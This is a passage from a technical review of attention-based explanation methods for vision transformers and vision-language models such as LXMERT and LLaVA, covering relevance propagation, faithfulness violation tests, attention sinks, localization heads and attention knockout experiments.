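No known study has repeated Jain and Wallace's adversarial search, or Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training, on an image classifier. In image research, "adversarial training" usually refers to a different method, in which a network is trained on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) found that this made the CLS attention maps of a small DeiT easier to interpret, with different heads marking different objects. It did not test whether a very different map could accompany the same predictions. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) describes an attack that changes only a small patch of the image. The patch attracts the ViT's attention and makes the prediction wrong, so the map and the prediction change together,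 as they should if attention matters.

Repeating the search directly on ViT-Base would require choosing which of its 144 attention matrices to alter. Altering only the last layer could make attention look like a worse explanation than it is. The CLS token may already be close to its final value by that layer, as in the largest DINOv2 model without registers, so almost any attention weights might give the same prediction.

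Pruthi and colleagues' design would probably be more informative. An experimenter could put a small coloured mark in the corner of each photograph, let the mark alone determine the label, and penalise a ViT for attending to the patches that contain it. Without the restrictions placed on BERT, the network could use self-attention to copy the colour into other patches in an early layer. It could very likely learn to classify the photographs perfectly while its last-layer map showed little attention on the mark.

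## Attention in models that combine images and text

Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention weights explain more when a model processes one input in light of another, but their results on paired texts mainly showed that the models depended on the weights. Visual question answering offers another test. If they are right, a model should attend to different parts of a photograph for "What colour is the gull?" and "How many boats are there?", and those parts should determine its answer. A few attention heads in recent models do follow the text closely. In general, though, raw attention is no better a guide to what produced the answer than it is to what produced the label in a ViT, and some of the image tokens with the largest weights contribute almost nothing.

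### How words and image regions exchange information

Cross-attention is one way to combine the two inputs. The queries come from one input, and the keys and values come from the other. LXMERT, a transformer for questions about images, uses cross-attention in both directions, so words attend to image regions and regions attend to words. It also uses self-attention within each input. Its image tokens are 36 regions chosen by an object detector, not a grid of patches. A word's cross-attention weights add up to 1 over these regions, so the word has to attend to the image even when nothing in the image is relevant to it.

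The alternative is to put the word and image tokens in one sequence and use only self-attention, as VisualBERT does. A word's attention weights then add up to 1 over both kinds of tokens together, and the image may get only a small share.

In both models the CLS token is part of the text, so the question can reach the classifier without passing through the image. They are therefore a fairer test than Vashishth and colleagues' SNLI model, where one of the two sentences could affect the answer only through the attention weights on the other.

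### Relevance matrices for two kinds of input

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended their corrected attention maps to models with cross-attention. The method uses four relevance matrices. $R^{tt}$ records how much each text token depends on each word of the input text, and $R^{ti}$ records how much it depends on each image region. $R^{it}$ and $R^{ii}$ do the same for each image token. Before the first attention layer, each token contains only its own information, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices and the other two start at zero.

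The method goes through the layers from first to last. In each one, it combines the heads as the earlier method did, with the gradient of the chosen answer's score, but it uses the attention weights themselves instead of their relevance:

$$\bar A = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big]$$

When text tokens attend to one another, each of them takes over part of what the others had already collected from both inputs:

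$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A R^{ti}$$

When text tokens attend to the image, the rules are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top} \bar A\, \bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{it}$$

The factor $\bar R^{ii}$ accounts for regions that had already mixed with other regions, and $(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}$ passes some of a word's new image relevance to the words it had drawn on earlier. The second rule is needed because an image token may contain information from the question. The bars on $R$ mark a rescaling that gives a token's own content as much weight as everything it has collected from its own input. The rules for image tokens are the same with $t$ and $i$ exchanged. A model with a single sequence, such as VisualBERT, needs only one matrix and the first rule.

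Suppose a question has two tokens, CLS and "gull", and an image has two regions, bird and sky. In a cross-attention layer, before any tokens or regions have mixed, $\bar A$ is (0.6, 0.1) for "gull" and (0, 0) for CLS, so these become the rows of $R^{ti}$. In the next self-attention layer, $\bar A$ for CLS is 0.2 on itself and 0.5 on "gull", so the CLS row of $R^{ti}$ becomes $0.5 \times (0.6, 0.1) = (0.30, 0.05)$. The map for the answer therefore highlights the bird, although CLS took nothing useful from the image directly.

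Chefer and colleagues tested the method on LXMERT with 10,000 questions from the VQA dataset. They removed tokens from either the image or the text, left the other intact, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They did this once starting with the most relevant tokens and once starting with the least relevant. For raw attention, they used the last cross-attention map to rank the image regions and the last text self-attention map to rank the words. The table also lists the difference between the two areas, which should be about zero for a random ranking.

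| Method | Image: highest first | Image: lowest first | Difference | Text: highest first | Text: lowest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 7.17 | 32.56 | 38.32 | 5.76 |
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 1.41 | 39.29 | 32.05 | −7.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 0.87 | 34.14 | 37.99 | 3.85 |
| Partial LRP | 52.82 | 60.90 | 8.08 | 24.22 | 45.15 | 20.93 |
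| Earlier relevance method | 52.75 | 61.46 | 8.71 | 21.68 | 48.24 | 26.56 |
| New method | 51.10 | 63.24 | 12.14 | 21.61 | 48.70 | 27.09 |

The new method did best throughout. The image columns vary less than the text columns because LXMERT can often answer correctly from the question alone, so removing image regions, even in a perfectly ranked order, could lower its accuracy only by a limited amount. Rollout ranked the words worse than chance.

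These figures allow a rough check of Vashishth and colleagues' prediction. On LXMERT, raw cross-attention achieves 59% of the new method's difference when image regions are removed (7.17 of 12.14), but raw attention achieves only 21% when words of the question are removed. On ViT-Base, which takes no question as input, raw attention achieves 58% when pixels are removed (21.56 of 37.29). Although the tests remove different things, the results show no sign that a question makes raw attention more informative.

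Leaving out relevance propagation, the most laborious part of the earlier method, barely affected the results. Putting it back slightly worsened the image results on LXMERT, and on ViT-Base the two methods' areas differed by less than one point. But accumulating relevance over the layers is essential. When each layer's matrix replaced the previous one instead of adding to it, the areas were the same in both directions (60.4 for images and 41.7 for text), so the maps no longer ranked the inputs by relevance.

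*Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) applies the same test to a later method and infers from the method's good image maps that its text maps are better too. This inference is risky because the methods in the table differ far more on text than on images.

### Highlighted inputs that weaken the answer

A removal test can show that a region matters without showing which way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, therefore check the direction. They take the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation score $w$, ignoring its sign, and remove it. With $f(x)_{\hat y}$ for the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$,

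$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

The explanation violates faithfulness if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Suppose a model answers "white" with a confidence of 0.70, and covering the region with the largest attention weight raises this to 0.80. Then $\Delta C = 0.70 - 0.80 = -0.10$, while the attention weight is positive. In the heatmap, the region appears to support "white", but it actually lowered the model's confidence in that answer.

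Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods, eight models and nine datasets. Four of the models were text networks with an LSTM or convolutional encoder. The other four answered questions about images: LXMERT, VisualBERT and two older non-transformer models. To limit the effect of unnatural inputs, the researchers averaged the results of three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token (for words) or a vector of zeros (for image regions).

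The table gives average violation rates. For the transformers, it also gives the rank correlation between the size of the scores and the effect of removal. Both transformers answered questions about images. The other models include the text networks.

| Method | Violations, other models (%) | Violations, transformers (%) | Rank correlation, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 | 0.00 |
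| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 | 0.36 |
| Attention times vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 | 0.14 |
| Rollout | – | 43.4 | 0.11 |
| Partial LRP | – | 46.1 | 0.30 |
| Input times gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 | 0.32 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 6.9 | 28.7 | 0.13 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | – | 26.5 | 0.30 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | – | 21.2 | 0.43 |

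In the transformers, raw attention failed for 45.4% of the examples, almost as often as random scores, but its rank correlation was the second highest in the table. Raw attention seems to identify which inputs matter, but not whether they count for or against the answer. Gradients alone helped little in these models, though they worked well in the simpler ones. Combining attention with gradients worked best, as it had in the ViT tests.

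Another comparison directly contradicts the prediction. Raw attention had a violation rate of 40% on VQA 2.0, where a model receives an image and a question, but 31% on Yelp reviews and 28% on AG News, where it receives only one text. The models differ as well as the tasks, so the question may not be the cause of the higher rate. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common when they added layers to their text models.

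They attribute raw attention's failures largely to its weights always being positive, which means it can't mark an input as opposing the answer. This explanation can't be complete, because Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method had the fewest violations of any method on the transformers, even though it drops negative values and so never produces a negative score. A method can pass without negative scores as long as it doesn't rank an opposing input first.

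The test also considers only the top input and only the sign of the change, so a rise in confidence from 0.700 to 0.701 counts as a violation. If the top region has no real effect on the answer, the sign is close to random. A violation rate of 45% may therefore mean that attention often highlights evidence against the answer, or that it often highlights regions that hardly matter.

### Image tokens that draw attention and add little

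Later work on vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5 found that many image tokens hardly matter. These models pass an image through a ViT, convert the results into tokens for a large language model, and place them before the user's text. The language model writes an answer one token at a time. Each token can attend only to those before it, so the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks, and only the text tokens can select what is relevant to the question.

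Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that certain image tokens receive large weights from every word. In one photograph, "knife" and "cup" drew attention to the same irrelevant spots as well as to the right objects. The tokens at these spots have extreme values in a few fixed entries of their vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, the same two that stand out in the token marking the beginning of the text, which language models are known to attend to heavily for no apparent reason. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. For a token vector $x$ with $D$ entries and the set $\mathcal{D}$ of special entries, Kang and colleagues calculate

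$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

and call an image token a sink if $\phi(x) \ge 20$, meaning that one of these entries is at least 20 times the typical size.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the sinks matter by blocking the text tokens' attention to them in LLaVA-1.5-7B and running the model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it significantly. They also multiplied each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done for BERT's separator, and found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

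They point out that the blocking experiment puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and that it used new random tokens in every layer, whereas sinks tend to persist from layer to layer. Their evidence that sinks lie in the background is also modest. On photographs from Pascal VOC, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens.

A sink that adds nothing can still affect the result by taking up weight. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, to the other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that already attended to non-sink parts of the image improved LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly on most benchmarks, for example from 84.8% to 85.9% accuracy on POPE. Doing it in every head left the model unable to produce usable answers, and it scored zero. A head that gives 0.90 of its weight to sinks and 0.02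 to the rest of the image would end up with 0.56 on the rest of the image, whether or not that was useful. Blocking only the image sinks is probably harmless because the beginning-of-text token can still absorb the weight.

These sinks resemble the high-norm tokens that registers remove from vision encoders, but their extreme entries match those of the language model's own sinks, so adding registers to the image encoder might not remove them.

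### Heads that locate the object

The average attention map in these models is noisy, but some individual heads are very precise. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched for such heads in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, using 1,000 images from RefCOCO, a dataset in which a short description refers to one object in each picture. For every head, they recorded how the last text token attended to the image.

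They first discarded heads that gave the image only a small share of their weight on average (below 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). For each remaining map, they marked the image tokens above the mean, grouped adjacent ones into clusters, and calculated the spatial entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of marked tokens in cluster $i$. A single cluster gives 0, and four equal ones give about 1.39. They noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy for each image and kept the three that appeared most often over the whole collection. The criteria do not use the object's true position.

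Adding up the three maps and drawing a box around the brightest area was enough to find most objects. On the RefCOCO validation set, the box overlapped sufficiently with the correct one in 86.5% of cases for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 87.2% for the 13B version. Shikra, a model trained specifically for this task, scored 87.0% and 87.8% at the same sizes. Across ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 87.2%.

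Results depend heavily on which heads are selected. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, selecting heads only by their share of attention on the image gave 23.9%, and selecting only by entropy gave 31.3%. Applying both criteria to each image separately, instead of fixing the heads in advance, gave 67.4%. Someone who picks the tidiest attention maps for a single image will therefore often be misled, because a compact bright area may be unrelated to the text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that averaging attention over all layers, or over the first half, also did poorly at locating the evidence for an answer in six models on four datasets.

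The localization heads are the best support for the prediction so far, since their maps follow the description even when a picture contains several similar objects. But the box test only measures whether a head finds the object, so it doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that head. Ray and colleagues had already shown a model that attended to a dump truck and called it a pickup. The other study by Kang and colleagues comes closer to testing dependence. Blocking the image in the heads that attend to its non-sink parts reduced performance more than blocking it in random heads, and blocking it in the remaining heads made little difference.

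### Blocking attention between groups of tokens

In a transformer, tokens can pass information to each other only through attention. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to trace how an image affects an answer. Its method, attention knockout, sets the scores between two groups of tokens to minus infinity in chosen layers, so the softmax gives those connections zero weight. If the probability of the answer then falls, information useful for the answer was passing between the two groups in those layers.

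The researchers tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, with an average of about 920 examples per type. Some questions asked for an attribute, such as whether a door was wood or metal, and others asked for a comparison of two objects. The researchers separately blocked attention from the question to the whole image, from the question to the regions containing the relevant objects, and from the last position, where the model produces its answer, to the image and to the question.

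The results suggest that information moves in stages. In the lower layers, general information about the image moves to the question tokens. In the middle layers, details of the objects the question is about move to the same tokens. In the higher layers, the combined information moves from the question tokens to the last position. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so this pattern may not hold when a model gets the answer wrong.

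*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found a similar route in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that takes video and sound as input. Blocking the question's attention to the video and sound tokens in the middle layers caused large drops in performance on every task. Blocking the last position's attention to those tokens had almost no effect.

This is a problem for a common type of heatmap, which shows how the last token attends to the image just before the model answers. In a model like this one, the answer hardly uses those connections. The heatmap could outline the correct object and still not show how the information reached the answer, because the question tokens had already collected it.

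Knockouts can also reveal attention that hurts a model's performance, which the violation test is meant to detect. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that blocking visual information in the deep layers of two audio-visual models improved their understanding of the sound, though less in one than in the other. The paper notes that because the method blocks nine layers at a time, some information may pass outside that window. *From Vision to Language* (2026) applies knockouts to video models, dividing the input into meaningful regions and blocking them separately.

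The prediction therefore holds for some of the attention in these models but not for attention maps in general. Question tokens do draw information from the objects the question is about, and blocking that attention makes the answer worse. But a heatmap doesn't show which heads, layers and text tokens are involved, so researchers had to find them by searching or by intervening in the model.

Even a knockout gives no direct evidence about pixels, because the image encoder is itself a ViT and may have moved information between image tokens before the language model received them.
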